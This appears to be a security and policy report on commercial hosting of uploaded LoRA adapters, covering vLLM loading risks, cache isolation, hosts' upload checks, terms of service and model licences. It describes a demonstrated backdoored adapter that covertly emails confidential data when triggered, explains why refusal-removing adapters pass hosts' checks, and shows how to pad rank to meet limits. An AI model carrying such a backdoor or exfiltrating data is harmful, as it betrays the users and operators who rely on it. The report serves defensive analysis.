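Adapter weights usually come as pickle or safetensors files. Pickle, which older files use, is Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading a malicious file can run an attacker's code on the host's machine. That code might steal other customers' adapters or prompts. A safetensors file contains a list of names, shapes and number types, followed by the numbers themselves, with no instructions to run.

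vLLM loads the safetensors file if the adapter has one. Otherwise it accepts a pickle-based file and loads it in a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, which is supposed to permit only the operations needed to rebuild weights. The restriction has failed before. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050122* (2026), a security bulletin, describes a flaw in which a crafted model file could run code even in this mode. vLLM versions before 0.7.0 had a simpler problem, recorded in Miggo's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025): a malicious base-model file could run code when the server loaded it.

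Ordinary requests, as well as model files, can put the server at risk. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) records a flaw in vLLM versions 0.10.2 and later that let a user crash the server, and possibly run code on it, by sending serialized data in a request.

A host can avoid most of the danger from adapter files by accepting only safetensors and rejecting uploads that include anything executable. It should also keep uploads out of vLLM's cache directories, because vLLM loads files from them without checking their integrity, and some of the cache formats can run code. These measures protect the host's machines but don't block adapters that remove a model's refusals, since such an adapter can be a valid safetensors file.

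### Keeping customers' requests apart

vLLM has to keep adapters apart in the KV cache as well as within a batch. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, vLLM reuses the stored keys and values, which are correct only for the adapter that produced them. If a law firm's request reused text that a game studio's adapter had processed, the answer would come partly from the game studio's model.

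To prevent this, vLLM cuts text into blocks and gives each block a label, as described in vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*. For block i, the label is

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, tᵢ, e)

- hash is a function that turns its inputs into a short code. Different inputs should give different codes.
- hᵢ₋₁ is the previous block's label, so each label depends on all the text before it.
- tᵢ is the list of tokens in the block.
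- e is any extra information needed to tell blocks apart, including the adapter's ID.

A request can reuse a block only if the labels match. Two customers whose prompts start with identical instructions get different labels from the first block on, because their adapters have different IDs. Before version 0.11, vLLM didn't guarantee that different blocks would get different labels. It now uses SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, by default. Operators can still choose a faster hash that has a slightly higher risk of giving different blocks the same label.

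When the loading function replaces an adapter's weights in place, it keeps the adapter's old ID, so the server may keep text processed with the old version. A host that updates adapters this way should make sure the server discards that text.

Requests that share an adapter can leak information too. An attacker could guess how another user's prompt begins, send the guess, and measure the delay. A fast answer would suggest that the server had already processed the same text. vLLM lets a request include a salt, an extra value that goes into the first block's label, so that only requests with the same salt can share stored text. A host could give each customer or end user a separate salt, though the server would then have to repeat some computation.

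### Red Hat's backdoored adapter

A demonstration that Red Hat published in September 2026 shows that vLLM's loading checks reveal little about an adapter. Mike Hepburn of Red Hat used vLLM 0.25.1 to reproduce an attack devised by the security company Origin. The adapter had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. It took up 35 MB and had rank 16, which is within vLLM's default limit. The base model was from Alibaba's Qwen family and had half a billion parameters.

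Training took about six minutes on a consumer graphics card and used 270 examples. In 130 of them, the user's message contained confidential drug research, and the model emailed the data to an outside address before giving a normal reply. In the other 140, it answered public questions, took notes and sent legitimate emails, so that it would learn to behave normally otherwise.

Hepburn loaded the adapter through the runtime endpoint and reported results for four prompts. The adapted model handled a routine email and a public question properly, but it secretly sent out the data in the two prompts that contained confidential research. The base model handled all four properly. The email tool was a stand-in that wrote to a local file. The test and the model were both very small, but they are enough to show that vLLM will load such an adapter and that a few routine prompts can fail to reveal the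 backdoor.

The attack took three requests: load the adapter, send the prompt, and unload the adapter. Hepburn writes that loading leaves no audit record beyond a standard success code. But the current vLLM code logs the adapter's name and path, so an operator who keeps the server's logs would have some trace.

Red Hat recommends these controls:

- Keep runtime loading off in production and load only approved adapters at start-up.
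- Store adapters in a private registry and identify each by its SHA-256 digest, a code computed from the file's contents, so that nobody can swap the file unnoticed.
- Record who trained each adapter and on what data, and sign the result.
- Test adapters with adversarial prompts before they go into production.
- Let only the gateway reach the vLLM server, and block unexpected outgoing connections.

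The article promotes Red Hat products that enforce several of these controls. Most of the advice is sound without the products, but it suits a company running its own adapters better than a host that continually accepts uploads. Loading adapters only at start-up would mean restarting servers for new customers. Blocking outgoing connections can stop an adapter from emailing data to a stranger, but it doesn't prevent the harm from an adapter that removes refusals, because that harm is in the answer the host has to deliver.

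Hepburn also argues that scanning an adapter file can't reveal what behaviour its weights encode. The demonstration included no scanner, and researchers have built detectors for backdoored adapters, so this claim needs separate evidence.

### NVIDIA Dynamo and KServe

Large hosts often run many vLLM servers under a management layer, which may have its own way of registering adapters. NVIDIA's Dynamo, for example, supports loading adapters at runtime. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, an administrator can either describe the adapter in a configuration record, which makes Dynamo load it on every matching server, or send a load request to a system port. This port is separate from where customers send prompts, and NVIDIA says to keep it on a trusted administrative network. Dynamo also includes the adapter's name in its labels for stored text, so it can send a request to a server that has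 already processed the same opening text with the same adapter.

KServe, an open-source system for running models on clusters of machines, has no built-in support for loading adapters at runtime. According to KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, the operator lists the adapters in the service's configuration, and the servers load them at startup. This matches Red Hat's first recommendation, but it makes frequent uploads impractical. KServe's developers also suggest keeping the adapters' total memory to roughly 1% of the base model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 160 MB, or just under two of the 84 MB adapters in the fifty-customer example. Neither system's guide describes any test of an adapter's behaviour, so a host that uses either system still has to add its own.

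## Which commercial hosts accept customers' adapters, and what do they check on upload?

At least five commercial hosts let customers upload adapters trained elsewhere: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Weights & Biases, Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The checks they document cover file format, size, rank and compatibility with the base model. None of their upload guides describes testing how the adapted model behaves or whether it still refuses harmful requests, though the hosts may run undisclosed checks.

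These companies sell two kinds of service. With serverless inference, many customers share the host's machines and pay by the token. With a dedicated deployment, the host reserves machines for one customer, who generally pays for machine time.

Together AI and Fireworks AI, which specialize in running open-weight models, put uploaded adapters mainly on dedicated machines. Weights & Biases (W&B), better known for software that tracks machine-learning experiments, runs them on shared machines, as its *Use Serverless LoRA Inference* explains. The network company Cloudflare also runs them on shared machines, through its Workers AI service, and its *Using LoRA adapters* gives the rules. On Amazon's SageMaker, customers choose both the machines and the base model. AWS's *Get recommendations for models with LoRA adapters* sets out SageMaker's limits.

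| Host | Where an uploaded adapter runs | Base models | Rank | Who can use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Dedicated machines, merged into the base model | Those on its list for dedicated inference | No limit given | The customer's project or whole organization | Cost of the dedicated endpoint |
| Fireworks AI | Dedicated machines; serverless for some base models, in preview and on request | Selected models | 4 to 64 | The customer's account, unless the customer publishes it | From $8 per GPU-hour, or by the token on serverless |
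| W&B | Shared machines | Six models with 8 to 120 billion parameters | Up to 16, or 64 for gpt-oss-120b | Callers with a W&B key who name the adapter's team and project | The base model's token price, plus storage |
| Cloudflare | Shared machines | Selected Mistral, Gemma and Llama models | Up to 32 | The customer's account | Free during the open beta |
| AWS (SageMaker) | Machines the customer rents | The customer's choice | Up to 512 | Callers of the customer's endpoint | Machine rental |

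Because a rank-one adapter can be enough to remove refusals, none of the maximum ranks would block one. Fireworks AI's minimum rank of 4 wouldn't either, because a customer can pad the adapter to rank 4 by adding three rows of zeros to A and three columns of zeros to B. This leaves the product BA unchanged, and multiplying α by four keeps α/r the same, so the padded adapter behaves exactly like the original.

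### One upload at Together AI

Suppose a small firm finds an adapter on Hugging Face that makes a model's fiction livelier. Running it at Together AI takes five steps.

1. **Register the adapter.** The firm creates a record in its project, gives the adapter a name, and picks the base model from a list of those Together AI supports for dedicated inference.
2. **Import the files.** The firm gives the address of the Hugging Face repository, and Together AI's servers fetch the files. The firm could also upload them from its own computer or give a temporary link to an archive on Amazon, Google or Cloudflare storage. Together AI rejects other addresses, such as an unencrypted web link or a bare IP address.
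3. **Wait for validation.** Together AI automatically checks the file format, which must be safetensors, and whether the adapter fits the base model that the firm picked. If a check fails, the firm gets a list of errors, each with the rule, its severity and an explanation.
4. **Deploy.** One command creates an endpoint, merges the adapter into a copy of the base model, and sends all the endpoint's traffic to the result.
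5. **Send requests.** The firm's product calls the endpoint by name, as it would for any other model on a dedicated machine.

Together AI requires an upload to contain two files, one for the adapter's settings and one for its weights. It accepts weights only in the safetensors format, which avoids the risk that loading a pickle file will run an attacker's code. Its guide requires the adapter to pass validation before deployment if the customer requests a specific revision, but doesn't specify whether this also applies when no revision is requested.

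The firm never has to open the file or try the adapter. The weights can go straight from a stranger's repository to the host, so an end user may be the first person to see how the model responds to a harmful request. The host does know the source of an adapter imported from Hugging Face. Together AI could read the repository's description, which would expose an adapter that its author advertises as uncensored. But a customer could hide the source by downloading the file first and uploading it under another name.

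Some features of Together AI's process would also help with screening. Importing copies the files, so the repository's owner can't change the deployed adapter later, as they could with vLLM's Hugging Face plugin. Together AI doesn't support versions of an uploaded adapter, so a customer who retrains one has to upload it again under a new name, and a reviewer would see it as a new adapter. There is also time for a short automated test, because a dedicated machine has to load the whole base model before it can answer requests.

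### Together AI's move away from shared machines

In December 2024, when Together AI published *Announcing Serverless Multi-LoRA*, it still ran customers' adapters on shared machines. Customers could upload adapters, for example from Hugging Face, and run them on serverless models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They paid the base model's price per token and nothing for idle machines. Together AI batched requests for different adapters and fetched adapters in advance, much as S-LoRA does, and reported up to 90% of the base model's performance.

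Together AI's current guide covers only dedicated inference for uploaded adapters, with the adapter merged into the base model. The company still offers deployments where several adapters share one running base model and each request selects an adapter, but it describes these for adapters trained on its own platform. Each such deployment apparently holds a single customer's adapters and runs on machines reserved for that customer.

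A host knows more about an adapter it trained than about one it received. Customers who train on Together AI upload a dataset, which the host could search for harmful requests paired with compliant answers. If the adapter was trained elsewhere, the host has only the finished weights. Together AI doesn't give this as its reason for treating the two differently, and the reason may be purely technical.

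Fireworks AI has changed its policy on serverless adapters more than once. It used to advertise hundreds of adapters at the price of a single base model, which it put at $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. In May 2025, *Easier & faster LoRA fine-tune deployments on Fireworks* still mentioned adapters on some serverless models. A later guide, *Custom Models*, allowed uploaded adapters only on dedicated deployments, not serverless. The newest version of that guide allows them on serverless again, but only for selected base models and for customers who request access to the preview.

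Compression is one technical reason for using dedicated machines. Hosts often store each of a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. According to Fireworks AI's *Deploying Trained Models*, the company's servers can load separate adapters only onto 16-bit models, but many of its base models run in 8 or 4 bits by default. Keeping a 16-bit copy just for adapters would take two to four times as much memory as the compressed model. Cloudflare also doesn't accept adapters for compressed models. Mixture-of-experts models need large adapters, which would make sharing even harder.

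Dedicated machines also raise the price of generating a few harmful answers. A hundred answers of 500 tokens each come to 50,000 tokens, which would have cost one cent at Fireworks AI's old price for Llama 3.1 8B. Fireworks AI now charges $8 an hour for an H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and bills by the second with no charge for start-up. Ten minutes would be enough to generate the answers and would cost about $1.33. That is more than a hundred times the old price, but it would hardly deter anyone.

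The price matters more to the host. A customer who runs one H100 all month pays about $5,760, so a $25 human review would take less than half a percent of the first month's payment. A customer who leaves after ten minutes wouldn't cover the cost. A host could require a minimum payment or a verified company account before it runs an outside adapter. Either requirement would be easier to justify for dedicated machines than for a service that sells tokens by the cent.

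### How Fireworks AI runs uploaded adapters

A customer with a dedicated deployment at Fireworks AI can serve adapters in two ways. In a live merge, the host adds one adapter to the base model when the deployment starts, and the result runs at the base model's speed. In a multi-LoRA deployment, the customer starts the base model and loads adapters onto it, up to 100 according to Fireworks AI's *Cost structure*. Each request then names both an adapter and a deployment. Fireworks AI says the first token often takes 10% to 30% longer this way. The delay depends more on the number of simultaneous requests than on the number of loaded adapters.

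A host can still examine an adapter after merging it into the base model. Fireworks AI merges the adapter at deployment but keeps the uploaded file as a separate item, which the customer can list and download. It could therefore inspect that file at any time, even when only the merged copy is running.

An uploaded adapter needs a settings file that gives its rank and lists the matrices it changes. Fireworks AI allows changes to the usual attention and feed-forward matrices, and to the output layer for some model families, but not to the token embedding matrix. It marks an upload as ready once validation succeeds. These limits don't prevent an adapter from removing a model's refusals, because it can do that by changing only the attention and feed-forward matrices.

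Models uploaded to Fireworks AI are private to the customer's account by default, but the customer can publish them in the host's catalogue, where anyone with an account can deploy them. This seems to apply to adapters too, since Fireworks AI handles them as a type of model. If a customer published an adapter that removes refusals, Fireworks AI would be distributing it to other users, as a repository does, and also selling them the computing power to run it.

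### Weights & Biases and Cloudflare load uploads onto shared machines

At W&B, the customer saves the adapter as an artifact, W&B's term for a stored file with a version history, and states which base model it belongs to. To use the adapter, the customer puts the artifact's address in the model field of a request. W&B then loads the adapter onto a base model that is already running, so the adapter never needs its own deployment. The customer pays to store the file and, when the adapter is used, for tokens at the base model's price.

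W&B's *Introducing Serverless LoRA Inference* says the adapter can come from anywhere, including a third party. The guide lists six base models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, three Qwen models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The maximum adapter rank is 64 for gpt-oss-120b and 16, vLLM's default, for the other five.

W&B has little time to screen an adapter, because the customer can send a request as soon as the artifact is stored, and W&B loads the adapter when that request arrives. W&B could still start a test on upload, or hold the first request until the test finished. Each approval would have to cover only one version of the file, because the address in W&B's example ends in "latest" and can lead to different weights after the customer's next upload.

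Cloudflare introduced its service in April 2024. *Running fine-tuned models on Workers AI with LoRAs* (2024) explains that Cloudflare keeps base models loaded on its GPUs, fetches an adapter from its own storage when a request needs it, and uses Punica's kernel to process requests for different adapters in one batch. At launch, adapters were limited to rank 8 and had to be smaller than 100 MB, and each account could try up to 30. The limits have since risen to rank 32, 300 MB and 100 adapters, according to Cloudflare's documentation of August 2026. The service is still in open beta and free.

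The size limit permits large changes to a mid-sized model. A rank-32 adapter for all seven matrices in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 168 MB. A rank-one version would take up about 5 MB, so an account's maximum of a hundred adapters would fill about 500 MB of the 30 GB allowed.

Cloudflare accepts only two files per adapter, with fixed names, and the weights must be in safetensors format. The customer must add a line to the settings file identifying the base model's family as Mistral, Gemma or Llama. Cloudflare links to a list of compatible adapters on Hugging Face and says that, in general, any adapter within its limits should work. In its example upload, the command-line tool shows the adapter as ready to use as soon as the files arrive.

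Customers can't currently change an adapter's files after uploading them to Cloudflare. They have to create a new entry, so an approved entry would keep its approved weights. Cloudflare plans to allow edits, and if it screened adapters, it would then have to repeat its checks after each edit. The launch post tells customers to follow Cloudflare's terms of service and the base models' licences, but this requirement doesn't involve inspecting the file.

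### Amazon SageMaker and Tinker

SageMaker leaves more choices to the customer. The limits in AWS's guide apply to a tool that recommends machines for a base model with one to ten adapters. The customer keeps the adapters in Amazon's storage service and gives SageMaker permission to read them. SageMaker then tests possible configurations, reports figures such as tokens per second, and recommends a type and number of machines. Once deployed, all the adapters share one base model, and each request specifies which adapter to use.

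The maximum rank of 512 comes from vLLM, which SageMaker uses here. SageMaker serves all of a customer's adapters at a single rank, rounded up to the nearest one vLLM supports, so adapters of ranks 4 and 12 would both run at rank 16. If an adapter's rank exceeds 512, the job fails with an error.

Tinker, from Thinking Machines, is mainly a service for training adapters. Customers write a short training program, and Tinker runs it across many GPUs. When the service opened to everyone in December 2025, it added a way to send test prompts to a model during training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). The article doesn't describe a way to upload an adapter trained elsewhere.

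Adapters trained on Tinker can be run elsewhere, though. Fireworks AI's deployment guide mentions Tinker adapters among those that customers load onto its machines. Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker, could notice a training dataset full of harmful answers, but Fireworks AI would receive only the weights. Unless the two companies share information, Fireworks AI has to judge the adapter without knowing what data it was trained on.

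### What the documented checks would catch

The hosts' requirements differ in detail, but they all serve to make sure that the adapter will load and run.

| Host | Documented checks and requirements |
|---|---|
| Together AI | Settings file present; weights in safetensors format; compatible with the base model |
| Fireworks AI | Settings file present; weights in safetensors or .bin format; rank from 4 to 64; changes only permitted matrices |
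| W&B | Standard PEFT format; trained on a supported base model, which the customer names; rank within that model's limit |
| Cloudflare | Exact file names; weights in safetensors format; under 300 MB; rank up to 32; model family stated |
| AWS (SageMaker) | Standard PEFT format; weights in safetensors or .bin format; rank from 1 to 512; enough memory on the recommended machines |

Fireworks AI and AWS accept .bin files, which are usually pickle files and can carry code. Both may load them safely, but their guides don't explain how. Together AI and Cloudflare avoid this risk by requiring safetensors.

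Two of the hosts do run a customer's model during their checks. When a customer deploys a model that handles images, Fireworks AI sends the model a sample image and stops the deployment if the model can't process it. SageMaker's recommendation tool runs the base model and adapters together to measure their speed. Neither check tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, but they show that a host can run prompts through a customer's model before it goes into service. A host could run harmful test prompts at the same point.

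A host that added such a refusal test would have to make sure the adapter was active. Fireworks AI warns of a fault in which a multi-LoRA deployment silently falls back to a default setup that rejects adapters. The customer may then get the base model's answers with no error message. Any adapter would pass a refusal test in that case, because the base model would be answering the prompts. The host could guard against this by also sending prompts that the adapted model should answer differently from the base model.

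A host that tests adapters would need to test full models in the same way, because a customer could merge a refusal-removing adapter into a base model on their own computer and upload the result as an ordinary full model. This takes more storage and a longer upload, but little extra skill. Together AI and Fireworks AI both accept full models as well as adapters, and SageMaker customers can supply their own base model.

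## What do hosts' terms and model licences say about removing refusals?

A customer who uploads a refusal-removing adapter usually doesn't break the host's rules just by running it. Together AI, Thinking Machines, Cloudflare and Weights & Biases (W&B) forbid harmful or unlawful uses, but none mentions a model's refusals in its terms. Some base-model licences are stricter. Meta forbids users of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 from removing safety measures, which probably include trained refusals. Many other open-weight models have licences that don't restrict use at all.

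### The terms of five hosts

Together AI last updated its terms on 19 May 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* date from 10 January 2026. Cloudflare covers Workers AI separately in its *Service-Specific Terms* of 9 June, and Weights & Biases sets out its rules in its *Master Service Agreement* of 29 June.

ConductAtlas, an automated archive of companies' terms, dates Fireworks AI's current terms to 10 July in its record *Fireworks AI Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas labels its summary as machine-written and not read by a person, and it has withdrawn some clauses it had published. The Fireworks AI entries below are therefore less certain than the others.

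The last column concerns indemnities. A party that indemnifies another promises to cover its costs if an outsider makes a claim against it.

| Host | What it bans | Who answers for adapters and outputs | Monitoring | When it may suspend | Indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Unlawful, obscene, pornographic or libellous material; encouraging crime | The customer, for prompts and outputs | Allowed | After a breach, to prevent a credible risk of harm or liability, or if the law requires it | The host covers some intellectual-property claims against the customer, up to $1 million |
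| Thinking Machines | Unlawful, deceptive or harmful uses; developing a model that violates the law or others' rights | The customer, for both | Allowed, with no obligation | Immediately, if it reasonably finds a violation, a security risk or possible liability | The customer covers the host |
| Cloudflare | Illegal or harmful content, stored or created | The customer, for its content, outputs and end users | No general clause for Workers AI | On suspicion, with no obligation to act | The host gives none for the models it supplies |
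| W&B | Unlawful uses; deceptive content; content that W&B reasonably finds objectionable | The customer, for both | No clause on monitoring content | On reasonable suspicion of a violation | Each covers the other, for different claims |
| Fireworks AI | Prohibited content | An organization answers for its employees and contractors | Not in ConductAtlas's record | At any time, with or without a reason | Not in ConductAtlas's record |

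### Banning uses and banning models

Most of these rules govern what a customer does with a model. Thinking Machines Lab comes closest to banning a kind of model, because its customers promise not to develop one that violates the law or other people's rights. That promise wouldn't normally cover a model just because it answers every question. It better fits, for example, a model whose training infringed someone's copyright.

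Weights & Biases (W&B) has a broader clause, in which customers promise not to send it "Prohibited Content", including anything W&B finds objectionable in its "sole, but reasonable, discretion". W&B's definition of customer data includes machine-learning models, so it could probably reject an adapter under this clause before anyone had misused it. Cloudflare can remove stored content, including adapters, that it judges harmful, but its examples, such as malware, phishing and child sexual exploitation, fit text, images and software better than model weights.

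Both hosts could therefore reject an adapter that removes refusals, but customers couldn't tell from the terms that this might be the reason. A host could write a more direct rule, such as a ban on models intended to produce certain kinds of content. Even that rule would be hard to apply, because an adapter that makes a model answer everything may not be intended to produce any particular kind of content.

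### Whose safeguards do the hosts protect?

Several hosts forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, but these clauses mainly protect the host's own systems. Thinking Machines Lab bans bypassing "the measures we may use to prevent or restrict access to the Services". "We" refers to Thinking Machines, so the ban would probably cover a moderation classifier that the company ran on its traffic. It less clearly covers the refusals in Llama, because Meta trained them into the model and they don't control access to the service.

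Thinking Machines could reply that a model's refusals are protected because the clause also covers features that "enforce limitations on use of the Services". This argument is possible but awkward for a company that sells customers a way to retrain a model's weights.

Together AI forbids customers to breach the "security or authentication measures of the Services" without authorization, or to test the service for vulnerabilities, but removing a model's refusals does neither. W&B's circumvention clause concerns subscription fees and plan limits. Cloudflare's Workers AI terms have no circumvention clause, but Cloudflare does require customers to follow the base model's terms.

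### Responsibility for the adapter

The hosts hold customers responsible for outputs, even when someone else wrote the prompt. Cloudflare makes customers solely responsible for the acts of their end users. A firm that offers a chatbot on Workers AI would therefore be responsible to Cloudflare if a stranger asked it for a phishing email.

Responsibility for the adapter file itself is less clear at Together AI. Customers are responsible for outputs and for "Your Content", but the company defines the latter as text, images or prompts, which doesn't describe an adapter well. An adapter trained by someone else may count as a third-party model, whose terms the customer must follow. One that the customer trained at home fits neither category well. This probably matters little, because the customer is still responsible for whatever the model writes with the adapter.

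Thinking Machines Lab mainly sells training, but its terms deal more explicitly with models that customers bring themselves. It calls these "Customer Models" and accepts no responsibility for them.

The terms differ more in their financial consequences than in what they ban. In a hypothetical case, a court orders a host to pay $200,000 over something a customer's adapter produced, and the customer was careless but no worse.

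- At Together AI, the customer gives no indemnity. Each side's liability to the other has a general limit equal to the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, so a customer who had paid $500 would owe at most $500. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.
- At Thinking Machines, the customer would owe the whole $200,000 plus reasonable legal fees. The indemnity covers any claim related to the customer's use of the service, and it has no upper limit.
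- At W&B, the customer's indemnity also has no limit. It applies if the use was unlawful or broke the agreement, among other cases.

An unlimited indemnity is worth only what the customer can pay. A fraudster with a false name and a stolen card would pay nothing under any of these contracts. The indemnity is more useful against an established company, which has assets to lose and a reason to test an adapter before uploading it.

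The hosts promise customers less legal protection in return. Weights & Biases indemnifies customers against some claims that its product infringes intellectual property, but not claims about content they generate with its AI features. Together AI's indemnity excludes claims that arise from a customer breaking a model's licence. If Meta sued a customer for removing Llama 4's safety measures, the customer would have to pay for its own defence.

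### Monitoring and zero data retention

None of the terms obliges a host to look for harmful adapters. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right, "but not the obligation", to review customers' use and content, automatically or manually. Together AI may monitor use to check that customers comply with the agreement. Cloudflare may suspend a customer or end user over a suspected violation but doesn't have to.

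Cloudflare's terms for its email service include two explicit provisions that its Workers AI terms lack. Customers consent to automated scanning of their messages for malware, phishing and spam, and Cloudflare may restrict new accounts to a limited "Sandbox" until they have a good record. A similar trial period for adapters would let a host limit how many requests a new customer could make while it checked the file.

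Some hosts that reserve the right to monitor use also offer zero data retention, which means they don't keep prompts or answers after serving a request. Together AI's customers can turn this on in their privacy settings, and it applies from then on. Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention* describes it as the default for open models. Fireworks AI holds prompts and answers in temporary memory during the request, and some prompt data can stay there for several minutes so that the server can reuse it. It still logs metadata, such as the number of tokens.

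Fireworks AI makes an exception for its Response API, one of the ways to send requests. It stores those conversations for 30 days by default, but a customer who wants to hide them could easily opt out by changing a setting. Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* sets separate rules for the data of customers who train on its platform.

Zero retention makes later checks harder because the host has kept no text, but a program can still examine a request while the server is processing it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes existing safety systems that do this one interaction at a time. In August 2026 the company previewed a system meant to find risks across several interactions while maintaining zero retention.

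Together AI's wording leaves some doubt about whether it allows even an immediate safety check. With zero retention on, the company promises not to use customers' data for "secondary purposes" except as needed to provide the service, and a safety check could count as part of the service or as a secondary purpose. It also allows itself to monitor for abuse using technical logs and usage statistics, but promises not to use this information in a way that identifies the customer. That makes it hard to act on a suspicious pattern, because the host needs to know whose account to suspend.

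These promises mostly concern prompts and answers. A host has to keep the adapter file to serve it, and test prompts written by the host aren't the customer's data. Together AI and Thinking Machines can rely on their monitoring rights to test an adapter at upload. W&B may use customer data, including models, to provide and improve its products, and Cloudflare may use customer content for much the same purposes. None of the four companies' terms expressly forbids such a test, so the companies could not easily cite their contracts as a reason for not running one.

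### What the base model's licence adds

An adapter changes a model that somebody else released, and that developer may have rules of its own.

| Licence or policy | Bans harmful uses | Clause on removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's policy for Llama 3 | Yes | None |
| Meta's policies for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Yes | Bans intentionally removing "safety measures" |
| Google's policy for Gemma | Yes | Bans attempts to get around "safety filters" |
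| Apache 2.0 and MIT | No | None |

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses such as violence, malware and fraud, but has no rule against removing refusals. It also requires people to tell end users about any known dangers of their AI system, so a customer who knowingly offers the public a version of Llama 3 without refusals may have to disclose that they are missing.

Meta later added a stricter rule. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids anyone to intentionally "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to turn on features that Meta has switched off. The *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 has the same clause. Llama 3.1, which several hosts offer, came out between Llama 3 and Llama 3.2, so customers have to check the policy for that release.

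Meta's clause probably covers an adapter made to remove refusals. Trained refusals are safety measures in the ordinary sense of the words, "remove" describes what such an adapter does, and the clause isn't limited to filters that Meta operates. But the clause belongs to the policy's first group of bans, which the Llama 3 version introduces as ways to "violate the law or others' rights". A novelist could argue that Meta only meant to forbid removing safeguards for those purposes. This reading is possible, but it would make the clause largely redundant, because other parts of the policy already forbid unlawful use.

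The word "intentionally" narrows the rule, because fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Meta expressly allows some fine-tuning, such as training Llama on more languages, if the result complies with the licence and use policy. Someone who downloads a fiction adapter without knowing that it removes refusals probably hasn't broken the rule.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* is worded more narrowly, banning attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". A filter usually means a separate program that checks prompts or answers, whereas a refusal comes from the model's own weights. The policy also forbids intentionally making Gemma, or a model derived from it, violate the policy's other rules. That would cover an adapter trained to write scam emails, but perhaps not one trained only to stop Gemma from declining harmless requests. The *Gemma Terms of Use* make the policy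 part of the licence, so it binds anyone who uses a Gemma model under those terms.

Apache 2.0 and MIT are general software licences that let people use, change and share a model for any purpose, mainly on condition that they keep the copyright and licence notices when they pass it on. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. Removing refusals from such a model doesn't break the licence, and neither does using the result for fraud, although fraud is still a crime and a breach of the host's terms.

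### How the licence becomes part of the host's contract

Hosts pass the model developers' rules on to their customers. Weights & Biases makes the terms of third-party models part of its own agreement. Thinking Machines Lab requires customers to comply with those terms but states that it isn't a party to them. Cloudflare may suspend a customer immediately for a suspected violation of a model's terms. Together AI makes customers responsible for compliance, and a model's terms prevail if they conflict with Together AI's own.

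Databricks, a data company that also hosts models, has a similar arrangement. Its *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* links each model to its licence and use policy and makes customers responsible for following them.

Whether an adapter breaks the host's contract can depend on the base model. A customer who deliberately runs a refusal-removing adapter on Llama 4 probably breaks Meta's policy. The host's contract requires customers to follow that policy, so the host can suspend the account even though its own terms don't mention refusals. If the customer ran an equivalent adapter on Qwen3, the host would have no licence violation to act on. W&B and Cloudflare each offer base models from several developers, so a customer who reads the licences can choose a model without such a clause.

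The host also needs a licence, since it runs the model. Under the Llama 3 policy, a licensee promises not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for banned purposes. The Llama 4 clause also covers anyone who facilitates the removal of safety measures. A host that knows nothing about an adapter can reasonably say that it didn't intentionally facilitate their removal. That defence would be weaker if the host had tested the adapter, found the refusals gone and served it anyway. Meta's wording gives hosts a reason to act on failed tests, but it may also discourage some from testing.

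Meta and Google could enforce their own licences against customers or hosts, but they would have difficulty discovering violations because the adapter is usually private and they receive neither the file nor the traffic. Meta provides an address for reporting violations, which helps only if somebody else notices one. The host has the file and processes the traffic, but hasn't promised to check either.

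Together AI, Thinking Machines and W&B each rule out rights for third parties in their terms, so victims of misuse can't enforce them. For example, someone who lost money to a scam written on Together AI's machines couldn't sue the customer for breaking Together AI's terms, and would have to rely on laws that apply regardless of the contract.

### Three customers with the same adapter

Three customers upload the same refusal-removing adapter. One is a novelist who writes violent crime fiction. Another is a security tester with a bank's written permission to attack its systems and send its staff fake phishing emails. The third is a service that sells scam messages to fraudsters.

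| Terms | Novelist | Authorized security tester | Fraud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Allowed, unless the text is obscene, pornographic or libellous | Probably allowed, with limits on malicious code | Forbidden |
| Thinking Machines | Probably allowed, but the novelist can't present the text as human-written | Doubtful, because of bans on deception and malicious code | Forbidden |
| Cloudflare | Allowed, unless Cloudflare judges the text harmful | Doubtful, because outputs must be free of malicious code | Forbidden |
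| W&B | Allowed, unless W&B reasonably objects | Probably allowed, if the work doesn't threaten W&B's systems | Forbidden |
| Llama 3 policy | Allowed, with the same rule about human-written text | Doubtful, because of a ban on creating malware | Forbidden |
| Llama 4 policy | Probably forbidden, because of the adapter | Probably forbidden, because of the adapter | Forbidden |
| Gemma policy | Doubtful, depending on what "safety filters" means | Probably forbidden, because of a ban on phishing and malware | Forbidden |
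| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Allowed | Allowed | No licence restriction |

*These are readings of the wording; a host or a court could read it differently.*

The hosts' rules on violence are unlikely to be a problem for a novelist, since describing a murder isn't the same as encouraging one. Sexual content is riskier at Together AI, which bans pornography without an exception for literature. Claiming sole authorship may cause more trouble than using the adapter, because Thinking Machines Lab and Meta's Llama 3 policy both forbid representing outputs as human-generated. A novelist who published the model's chapters as entirely their own work would break both rules, even if the model's refusals were intact.

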